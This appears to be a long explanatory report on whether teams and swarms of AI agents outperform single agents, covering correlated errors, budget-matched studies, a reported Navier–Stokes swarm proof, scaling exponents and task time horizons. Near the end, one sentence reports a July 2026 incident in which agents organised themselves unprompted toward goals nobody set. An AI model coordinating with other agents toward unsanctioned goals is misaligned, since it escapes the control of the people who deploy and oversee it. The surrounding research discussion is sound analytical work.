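People may be unable to cross the threshold because their attention is limited, much of their knowledge is hard to put into words, and they have their own careers to consider. Copies of one model may not have these problems. The paper treats whether and when AI will cross the threshold as an open empirical question, and it describes today's models as fairly poor at coordinating. It presents its scenarios as results of its modeling assumptions, not as forecasts, and describes this formula as a little ad hoc.

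Current agents would be hard to place in the table because most benchmarks do not yet track coordination, as Imas says in a note on Substack. The model also measures how much a team produces, not whether it can solve a problem that no member could solve alone.

### Copies add hands but not skills

The coder and the writer in this example are both people. Imas and colleagues include only one type of AI, which a firm can copy as often as it likes, and every copy has the same strengths and weaknesses. If this AI scores 3 for both skills, it is more competent than either specialist alone, but a thousand copies still average 3 for each skill, while the human pair has a competence of 5. The main objection to expecting general capability from a large team of agents is that, if they all run on one model, they may get through more work without being able to do anything new.

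Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how often copies of a language model fail together. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, and assigned each player one of two secret conventions for what a hint meant. Three copies of the same model then read the record of the first two rounds and tried to infer each player's convention.

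When there was evidence available, a single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and all three copies were wrong at once 16% of the time. For the more capable Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 11% and 9%. If its copies had made mistakes independently, all three would have been wrong at once only 0.15% of the time. Opus 5.5 made far fewer mistakes, but all three copies shared most of them. Beaumaster and Schrater calculate that the three copies were equivalent to only 1.11 independent observers. Letting Opus 5.5 reason with 13 times as many tokens did not make it more accurate on these players.

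Whether shared mistakes hurt a team depends on how it uses its agents. If two agents are each wrong 20% of the time and one is a backup for the other, the team fails only when both are wrong. That happens 4% of the time if their errors are independent and 20% of the time if their errors are fully shared. But if the job needs both agents to be right, the team fails 36% of the time with independent errors and only 20% with fully shared ones. The objection is therefore strongest against teams that use extra agents as checkers, voters or judges, and weaker against teams that only divide up a job whose parts must all be right.

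### Mixing different models

One reply is to build the team from different models. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two varied agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. They argue that an extra agent helps only if it brings evidence the others lack, so two agents that reason in nearly the same way count as one. Variety can also come from prompts or tools. On a set of school maths problems, giving agents different personas raised the accuracy of their majority vote by 0.8 to 4 percentage points. But these were small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may gain less from each other's answers.

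There are signs that different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are more accurate and when they come from the same developer. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. In the Hanabi experiment, a mix of four Claude models did only slightly better than copies of the best one. All the observers were wrong 7.5% of the time with the mix and 9% of the time with the copies.

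The overlap depends on the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared models from three companies on four optimisation problems and found that their results were largely unrelated on three. So a company can't assume that a second supplier's model will catch the first one's mistakes, but it can test this on its own work.

Even when a group's members have the necessary skills, the group needs a way to identify which member is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one gave the right answer. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. A perfect router would have scored 98.4%, but picking the right model for each question can be nearly as hard as answering it.

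### Different information and shared work

Identical agents can also help each other if they have different information. At the bank, one agent might read the customer's messages while another reads the card network's records. Neither may be able to tell from its own files whether a second charge was a mistake, but together they can. A single agent with access to both sets of files could do the same, so the case for a team is strongest when privacy rules or the volume of files prevent one agent from reading them all.

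Agents with separate information may also be less likely to make the same mistakes. In a large forecasting tournament, Beaumaster and Schrater found that people on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than people on different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training showed no such effect. The teams may not have formed at random, and the forecasters were people, so this is only weak evidence about AI agents.

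As Imas and colleagues point out, one copy can also pass its complete working state to another, including whole codebases and full context windows, whereas a person would have to write a summary. A copy that received everything the cargo bike subagent had read would still have the footnote about the battery.

Sharing full context works better for splitting up work than for combining the results. An agent can read the background once and then start ten copies that all know it, without briefing each one. But an orchestrator that took in everything its subagents had read would soon fill its context window.

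Sharing only the useful parts is a compromise, which *AgentFugue* (2026) tested with up to eight copies of one Qwen model. The copies searched for answers to 100 BrowseComp questions and shared partial findings through a common hub. Each copy became more accurate as others joined, up to about five copies, and each needed fewer searches. They still followed different paths, so agents with the same model need not all do the same work.

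In Imas and colleagues' terms, copying working state improves coordination but not competence. It also spreads errors. If the first agent has wrongly assumed that the market figures include bikes without motors, all ten copies start with that assumption. A separate agent that went back to the sources would be more likely to notice the mistake, but it would need its own brief and would have to repeat the reading.

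## Does a team of agents beat a single agent given the same computing budget?

Anthropic's team of research agents beat a single agent by 90%, but teams like it typically use several times as many tokens. A single agent also does better when it can think for longer or try a question more than once. Measuring the benefit of teamwork itself therefore requires giving the single agent the same computing budget as the team.

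### What counts as an equal budget

The simplest way to use more computing power on one agent is to ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. Researchers call this *self-consistency*, or simple voting. The attempts don't influence each other, so none of the gain comes from teamwork.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters by reworking an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which five copies of a model debated each question. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5%, and a vote among the five opening answers, taken before any debate, 74.7%. The debate beat a single attempt by 4.5 points, but it did about 3 points worse than the vote and used more computation.

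A debate among five agents uses more computing than a vote among five. If each agent answers twice and reads the other four answers before its second attempt, the debate takes ten calls to the model, and the agents read 20 answers between them. If an answer makes up half the tokens in a call, that reading uses as much computing as ten more calls, so the fair comparison is with a vote among 20 attempts.

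Tokens are only one kind of budget, and a team can finish sooner than a single agent but cost more. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources, including money, delay and the use of outside tools, and proposes a rule for experiments that can't hold them all equal. Under this rule, a team has no advantage if it fails to beat a single agent that used no more resources than the team did. To show a gain, the team has to beat a single agent that had at least as much to use.

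Across nine published studies, this approach puts teams 4.2 points below voting or budget-matched single agents on average, and 53 of the teams' 123 apparent wins over a single attempt disappear. However, six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and the gap was only 1.2 points in the comparisons that matched a resource. The nine also include the three main experiments below, so the average is not independent evidence.

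### A finance task and a crafting game

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT ran the broadest of these experiments, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). The current version of the paper covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a way of organising agents and a set of tasks. Early versions covered 180. The paper uses nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which have since been overtaken. The most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

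The models worked alone or in one of four kinds of team. In the *independent* design, three agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs. In the *centralised* design, an orchestrator directed three subagents. In the *decentralised* design, three peers debated. The *hybrid* design had an orchestrator but also let peers exchange some messages.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Weakest reported team, relative change |
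|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
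| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The finance questions typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. In the centralised team, one agent looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations. A single agent had to work through these one after another and covered less material. The team's success rate was 63.1%, 28 percentage points higher than the single agent's.

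In PlanCraft, an agent has to make an object from the materials it holds. A single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, laying out six blocks and crafting the wall. A centralised team split the same task among three agents. One was given the recipe, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third did necessary work. Messages between the agents used up effort needed for planning, and all four team designs did worse than a single agent.

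The budgets in this study were only roughly equal. Kim and colleagues describe the total reasoning tokens and the maximum number of steps as matched, but their appendix lists limits of 10 steps for a single agent, a combined 27 for three debating peers, and 45 for an orchestrator's subagents. Centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for single agents. The teams lost on PlanCraft despite doing more work, which makes that result more convincing. Their gain in finance is less convincing because a single agent with 28 turns might have closed part of the gap.

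The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and agents with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not counts of mistakes. Teams failed 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. In the summary figures, independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%. The independent teams also had no vote or check, so their results are weak evidence of how well independent attempts would do with a good way of choosing between them.

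Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model that correctly predicts the best design for 87% of new configurations from the benchmarks used to build it, compared with 20% for random guessing. But when they tested it on web research with three newer systems, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted each time that the hybrid design would be best, and the hybrid never was. A company with a new kind of task therefore has little reason to expect accuracy near 87%.

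Their simpler guide is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits the results for finance and PlanCraft but not WorkBench, where debating peers gained a little even though a single agent already succeeded on 63% of tasks. The evidence is also thin because it comes from only six benchmarks. When the analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being related, the link between a strong single agent and smaller gains from adding agents is no longer statistically significant, so I would treat the threshold as a hint.

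### What a handoff cannot add

In the Stanford comparison, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled the budget more tightly by capping the number of *thinking tokens*, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The questions, from the FRAMES and MuSiQue tests, required linking several facts, for example to find the birthplace of the founder of a company that made a certain product. A single agent got the same total budget that each of five kinds of team had to share: a chain of workers, parallel subtasks, specialised roles, a debate, and several attempts with a judge. The models were Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, all from 2025.

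| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Chain of workers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

These are averages over all the models and both tests. At 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team can do any useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent has the best average, but debate almost matches it at the larger budgets. The single agent also tends to leave more of its budget unused. With a 1,000-token budget on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 tokens per question as a single agent and about 530 in a chain.

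In one exception, debate scored 47.0% on MuSiQue and the single agent 41.9%, both using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, at 5,000 tokens. Asking the single agent to examine the question more carefully before answering raised its score to 45.5%.

Tran and Kiela explain the general pattern with the *data processing inequality*, a theorem from information theory. In plain words, rewriting a document cannot add information about the answer that the document didn't contain. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M a message that another agent writes from C. Then

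I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The proof is short. An agent that has C could write M itself and then reason from it exactly as the receiving agent would, so having C can never put it at a disadvantage.

However, the theorem assumes that the single agent has everything the team has and makes perfect use of it. The problem 347 × 86 contains all the information needed to work out the answer, but most people have to write down the steps. Similarly, an agent with limited attention may do better with a good summary than with 60 web pages.

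Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text they gave Qwen3. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the chain. At 70%, the chain did clearly better, probably because its separate steps helped filter out the nonsense. Blanking out tokens had a similar effect. But when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. The experiment supports an exception for badly corrupted text, and only suggests one for text that is merely long. It didn't test tasks too big for one context window, or tasks that need tools.

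The team and the single agent also each got some questions right that the other missed. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only when alone and 72 only in a chain. Choosing the correct answer whenever either one had it would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. Running the single agent twice and choosing the same way would probably produce some of that gain too.

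### When the evidence is already divided

The inequality gives no reason to prefer a single agent when each agent has information the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested such a case with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The copies had to choose one of four candidates. All five saw some evidence that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also had part of the evidence for the right one.

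After a debate, the agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A vote among agents with the same partial evidence, using almost the same amount of computation, was right only 1.0% of the time. The content of the agents' messages probably didn't cause the improvement over voting, because the score rose to 24.8% when their messages were replaced with messages about other questions. A single copy of the model with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

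The agents mentioned all their private evidence in only 6% of cases. A stronger model might do much better, but the result is a reason not to divide up evidence that one agent could easily read.

### A result in favour of teams

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), a paper presented at a student workshop of the ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, another 2024 model, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They compared voting with debate and with a *mixture of agents*, in which several copies of the model write answers, other copies read and improve them, and a final copy combines the results.

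One attempt scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times the computing budget, voting reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and the mixture of agents 71.4%. Voting stopped improving after about ten attempts, while the mixture kept improving. This may be because reading other answers helps a model find a solution that few of its first attempts contained, whereas a vote can only choose the most common answer.

The lead is small. On 1,000 questions, chance can move a score of 70% by almost 3 points in either direction, though comparisons on the same questions are somewhat less noisy. Wunderlich and colleagues also tried many team configurations and reported the best, which gave the teams more chances to get a lucky result.

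Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found no such lead on the same test with the smaller Llama model. With the same number of tokens, debate scored 1.5 points below voting, which is within the margin of error, and the mixture of agents scored 7.2 points below voting. The two studies differ in model size and in how they measure computing use, so neither refutes the other. On exam questions that one model can read in full, teamwork seems to have a small effect that depends on the setup.

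### Why teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known catalogue of failures in agent teams. The researchers studied seven popular systems, which ran mostly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with help from six expert annotators. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor design of the system or its instructions, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

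The seven systems, all from 2025, failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. These rates don't show how many of the failures came from working as a team, because each system had different tasks and a single agent would have failed some of them too. Imas and colleagues nevertheless cite the rates as a sign of how badly agents coordinate.

Many of the failures aren't specific to teams either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists how often most of the 14 kinds of failure occur. Among the most common are repeating a step (15.7%), acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%) and disobeying the task instructions (11.8%), all of which a single agent can do. Two failures that require more than one agent are much rarer: withholding information from another agent (0.8%) and ignoring another agent's input (1.9%).

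Other failures happen only when there are several agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which one agent dropped a correct view after its peers criticized it. In another case, the later agents in a pipeline produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

Pressure to agree also makes mistakes harder to notice. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on exam questions, five debating agents all settled on the same wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with only 2.4% for five separate attempts. A bank that skipped human checks whenever its agents agreed would miss many more errors if the agents debated than if they answered separately.

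It is hard to say how many of these failures keep a team from succeeding. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer taxonomy, covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often successful teams make the same mistakes.

### When a larger group splits into camps

Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied group size in *Flag Game*. Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag, guesses the country and exchanges guesses with others. When all the agents were GPT-4o and talked in pairs, accuracy was highest in groups of 16 and fell in larger groups.

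Small groups of agents often agreed on a wrong country. Large groups did so less often, but they tended to split between the right country and a plausible alternative. In one example with the French flag, a group of four agents lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white vertical stripes.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one piece in five identifies the right country and one in twenty points clearly to a rival. With four agents, there is a 41% chance that nobody has a decisive piece. With 16, that chance falls to 3%, and there is still a 44% chance that nobody has a misleading piece. With 64, at least one agent almost certainly has a misleading piece and will keep arguing for the rival, which explains the camps. In Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model, the fall in accuracy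 also depends on how readily undecided agents adopt the rival answer.

Sixteen agents is not the best group size for every task. The game gave larger groups more rounds, so it didn't hold the budget equal, and an agent that could see the whole flag would hardly need a group. In groups where all the agents could see each other's guesses, better instructions on how to weigh them raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. Teams that mixed GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4 did best.

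In a statement quoted in destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, Tanaka applies the findings to companies that deploy hundreds or thousands of agents, but the paper itself warns against drawing conclusions about deployed swarms from the game.

### Which tasks to divide

People designed the teams in all these experiments. The newest models in the comparisons with matched budgets were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which are well behind GPT-6 Astra. Training agents to cooperate might reduce some of the losses, such as those from pointless messages or from agents giving in to a wrong majority. Training could not restore information that a summary left out, though agents might learn to write better summaries or go back to the source.

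The evidence from late 2026 on this question is indirect. In October, Imas and colleagues cited estimates that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. But they also relied on the studies by Kim and Cemri, so their low opinion of AI coordination is based partly on results from older models.

For now, the studies support dividing a task among agents when its parts don't depend on each other's results and one agent would struggle to cover them all. The case for a team is stronger if something outside it, such as a program's tests, can check the result. A single agent is better when it can read everything it needs, when each step depends on the last, or when it already succeeds most of the time. The bicycle maker would therefore use separate agents to collect prices in different countries, and one agent to read all the findings and decide whether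 the company should enter the market.

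## What do hundreds or thousands of agents add?

Most of the teams in those experiments had only a handful of agents, but in September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 at once on a single mathematics problem. A group that large can finish a job sooner, or it can solve a problem that one agent would never have solved. If a hundred agents write the cargo bike report in ten minutes instead of three hours, the manager gets the same report sooner. Limited agents could add up to a general system only if together they can solve problems that none of them could solve alone.

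### Many attempts at the same problem

In the simplest kind of swarm, every agent tries the whole problem by itself. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, and a 99.4% chance in 100. If an agent solves a harder problem once in 10,000 attempts, anyone who tested it would conclude that it couldn't do the task, yet 10,000 copies would have a 63% chance of solving it at least once.

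One agent could make the same 10,000 attempts in a row and have the same 63% chance of success. But if each attempt took a day, it would need 27 years, so in practice the swarm could solve a problem that the single agent could not.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose a model always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the other 19. Its average success rate is 5%, but after 100 attempts at each problem it will still have solved only 5% of them. The Hanabi experiment, in which copies of a model mostly made the same mistakes, suggests that failures in real swarms are somewhere between fully independent and identical.

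Someone also has to recognise the right answer. If a checker passes every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones, 100 attempts with a 5% success rate produce about five right answers and one wrong answer that passes. When only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 10,000 attempts produce about one right answer and 100 wrong ones that pass. Harder problems therefore need a better checker. Mathematics suits swarms because a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas nobody can check a forecast of the cargo bike market until the year is over.

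### Dividing one job

When agents split a job instead of repeating it, the part that they can't split limits how much time they save. The rule is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction s of the job has to happen in sequence and N agents share the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

*Amdahl's law for AI agents* (Mathews, 2026) applies the law to programming. If one-tenth of a job has to be done sequentially, the job can never run more than ten times faster, however many agents work on it. Suppose a report takes one agent ten hours, including one hour of planning and final editing that only one agent can do. Ten agents finish in 1 hour 54 minutes, and a hundred finish in about 1 hour 5 minutes. Going from a hundred agents to a thousand saves about another five minutes.

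In *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, the blogger mempko gives the example of baking cookies. Ten friends can cut the time for a batch from 20 minutes to 11 by sharing the mixing and shaping, but even a hundred can't make the oven work faster. AI agents might similarly have to wait for a laboratory experiment, a slow set of software tests or a customer's reply.

Amdahl's law can overstate the gain from adding agents because it ignores the time spent writing briefs, duplicating work and merging results. It can also understate the gain, because it assumes the job stays the same size. With a hundred agents, the bicycle maker could ask about thirty countries instead of three. A long-running swarm at Cursor, which makes programming tools, built a web browser from scratch. According to Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, the browser succeeded as a proof of concept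 but fell far short of polished software. The same system struggled to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation.

### Ten thousand agents on one theorem

The most impressive result from a swarm so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists to forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions must keep doing so, or whether it can develop a *singularity*, in which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. This was one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open, each with a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

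OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026 that its agents had proved a singularity can form in a fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force. A vortex develops, spirals inward and becomes long and thin. Its core shrinks and speeds up without limit, but its energy stays finite. The hard part was making the breakdown come from the fluid's own motion, since an infinite force would have made the result trivial. The terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity become enormous but cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

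The official problem offers four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them settles it. A and B say that the motion always stays smooth, while C and D say that it can break down. OpenAI's system proved C and D. Because A and B are about fluids with no external force, the proof does not show whether the motion of such fluids can break down.

OpenAI had started its agents a week earlier, on September 1, on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They ran on an unreleased model that was still in training. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and each belonged to a group whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that the motion stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

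A group of nearly 100 agents worked on an easier problem, the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They solved the case with no external force in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and had received this kind of guidance.

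The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it. A large swarm needs this kind of checker because no mistake made along the way can remain in the final proof.

According to OpenAI, the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. If 10,000 agents shared this work equally, each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent a message about every 20 minutes. They averaged about 48,000 tokens of output per message, roughly half a novel, so they evidently did a great deal of work on their own between messages.

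### How much credit belongs to the swarm?

The Navier–Stokes result shows what a very capable model can do in a very large group, but not what the same model would have done in a smaller one. Noam Brown said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had no evidence the problem needed 10,000 agents. He thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are so expensive, Understanding AI reports. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

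Brown also said that he would give less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents, and that the real explanation was a very powerful model. Imas and colleagues cite this as an estimate for recent frontier breakthroughs in general, but Brown was talking about Navier–Stokes.

Brown's figure is a judgement, and it is hard to divide credit between the model and the number of agents. Perhaps a weaker model would have failed with any number of agents, while one copy of the stronger model would have needed years. In that case both the stronger model and the large number of agents were necessary, and no percentage describes their shares. Still, Brown publicly represents OpenAI's work on groups of agents, so he had little obvious reason to play down their contribution.

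Another set of results supports him. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189* says the model reached them with an average budget of three hours of "Pro-level compute" per question. These problems may have been much easier than Navier–Stokes, and Pro-level compute may include several parallel attempts. Even so, the model evidently did not need thousands of agents to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

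OpenAI's researchers also deserve some of the credit. They chose the problems, decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and arranged for ideas to pass between groups. Tomašev and colleagues' standard for a patchwork AGI requires the agents themselves to set the goals and coordinate the work, so this run would meet it only in part.

The researchers had also heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had already been solved. The rumour was false, but it may have helped by making the problem seem worth the money. It turned out to be about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an external force. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its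 models, but cannot rule it out.

### What happens as the number rises

Anthropic has tested groups of different sizes on the same work. According to Understanding AI, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report Anthropic published with the model) shows that the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to 10, and that adding more helped much less. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. In these tests, increasing the group from 10 or 30 agents to 100 mostly made the work faster.

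The futurist Ramez Naam argues that this is the general pattern. In an essay that also appeared on Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, he describes several ways output might grow with the number of agents. In many of them, output grows as the number of agents raised to some power. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the agents doubles the output, and a lower exponent means diminishing returns.

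| Exponent | Agents needed to double one agent's output | Output of 10,000 agents, compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 32 | 6.3 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 2.5 times |

Returns can be weaker still. If they are *logarithmic*, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, such as five points on a test. If they are *sub-logarithmic*, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Naam concludes that the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic or sub-logarithmic gains on harder problems.

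Naam contrasts this with the assumptions behind some predictions of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. In an illustrative model, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the effective amount of research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks existing data on groups of agents show gains far below both figures, though he wishes there were more data and expects to update his view.

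However, a test score can flatten without extra agents becoming less useful. Scores can't exceed 100%, so every curve eventually levels off, and a rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures. Single agents also face steep diminishing returns when given more thinking time, and Naam notes that many of those curves look roughly logarithmic too. Comparing extra agents with extra thinking time for one agent is therefore more informative.

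Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, makes such a comparison in *Swarm scaling* (September 2026). He uses economists' "stepping on toes" parameter, λ. If λ is 1, agents can share a task with no loss of efficiency. If it is lower, N agents get only as much done as N^λ agents would without that loss. Understanding AI reports his estimate for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as 0.5 to 0.7, similar to economists' estimates for human teams. Imas and colleagues give the range more precisely, as 0.48 to 0.68.

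With λ at 0.6, ten agents get as much done as one agent working four times as long. The customer gets the answer in a quarter of the time and pays for two and a half times as much computing. That can be worth the extra money, and Imas and colleagues point out that Ord's exponent leaves out the value of finishing sooner.

If Ord's range held for 10,000 agents, which is a big extrapolation, they would do as much work as one agent running 83 to 525 times as long. An 88-hour run would then equal ten months to five years of work by one agent. This fits Brown's view that the model mattered most, but it also shows why OpenAI might have wanted a swarm.

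But a single agent might not be able to keep going for five years. Ord notes in an online discussion that the usual measurements of how much longer thinking helps stop before an agent fills its context window, which holds a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. After that, the agent has to compress its earlier work to make room, and Ord guesses that further thinking would help less. An agent that wrote even a hundredth as much as the Navier–Stokes swarm would fill that window 1,300 times. On very long problems, a swarm may therefore compare better with a single agent than Ord's exponent suggests.

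There is also some direct evidence that teams can do what single agents can't. In a paper released on September 17, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley compared teams with single agents that had plenty of time and resources. According to Understanding AI, the teams scored higher on certain benchmarks, and on one task, only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. The patchwork hypothesis depends on results like these, but they come from only a few examples.

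### Models that have learned to cooperate

Much of the earlier evidence comes from models trained to reason individually. If organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do", as Mollick puts it in *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ord's exponent applies only to one generation of models and could rise with better training.

This is a good reply to the small-team experiments of 2025, but a weaker one to the results from late 2026. Anthropic was already working on groups of agents when it tested Opus 5.5, and Brown's low estimate is for a model from the company that has talked most about training agents to cooperate. Training also can't teach agents to divide up work that has to be done in sequence.

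Developers have practical reasons to keep trying. Splitting work among agents keeps each agent's context short, and running them in parallel shortens test runs. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points out that shorter runs matter when a developer has to wait days to learn whether a change to a model's training has helped.

Cooperation among agents does not always benefit the people running them. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is evidence that agents can organise themselves without being prompted, and towards goals that nobody set.

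### When speed turns into capability

Speed and capability are hardest to separate in AI research. A swarm that runs experiments faster doesn't become more capable itself, but it may lead sooner to a better model, which could solve problems that the swarm could not. Understanding AI reports that Brown doubts swarms will make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, though he does not rule out three times. By Amdahl's law, three times is the limit if a third of the work is made up of steps that agents can't share or shorten, such as waiting for a model to train.

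Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasters who make the case for a technological explosion usually overlook the limits on doing research in parallel. They ask how quickly technology can supply more research effort, but they also need to ask how quickly it improves people's ability to use that effort at once.

According to Naam, OpenAI's use of tokens per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. The experiments may have become better or more ambitious, which a simple count would miss. But agents and experiments on AI models both need chips, so adding agents leaves fewer for experiments.

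## How long a task can AI agents complete?

How well a team of agents does depends partly on how long a task one agent can complete, because an orchestrator has to cut a job into parts that its subagents can finish. If each agent can manage only an hour's work, a project that would take one person a month needs about 160 parts, and information can be lost at every handoff. If each can manage a week's work, the project needs only about four parts.

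METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with the *time horizon*. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. For example, an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

### From a stopwatch to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method, which starts by timing people on self-contained tasks. METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted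 a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

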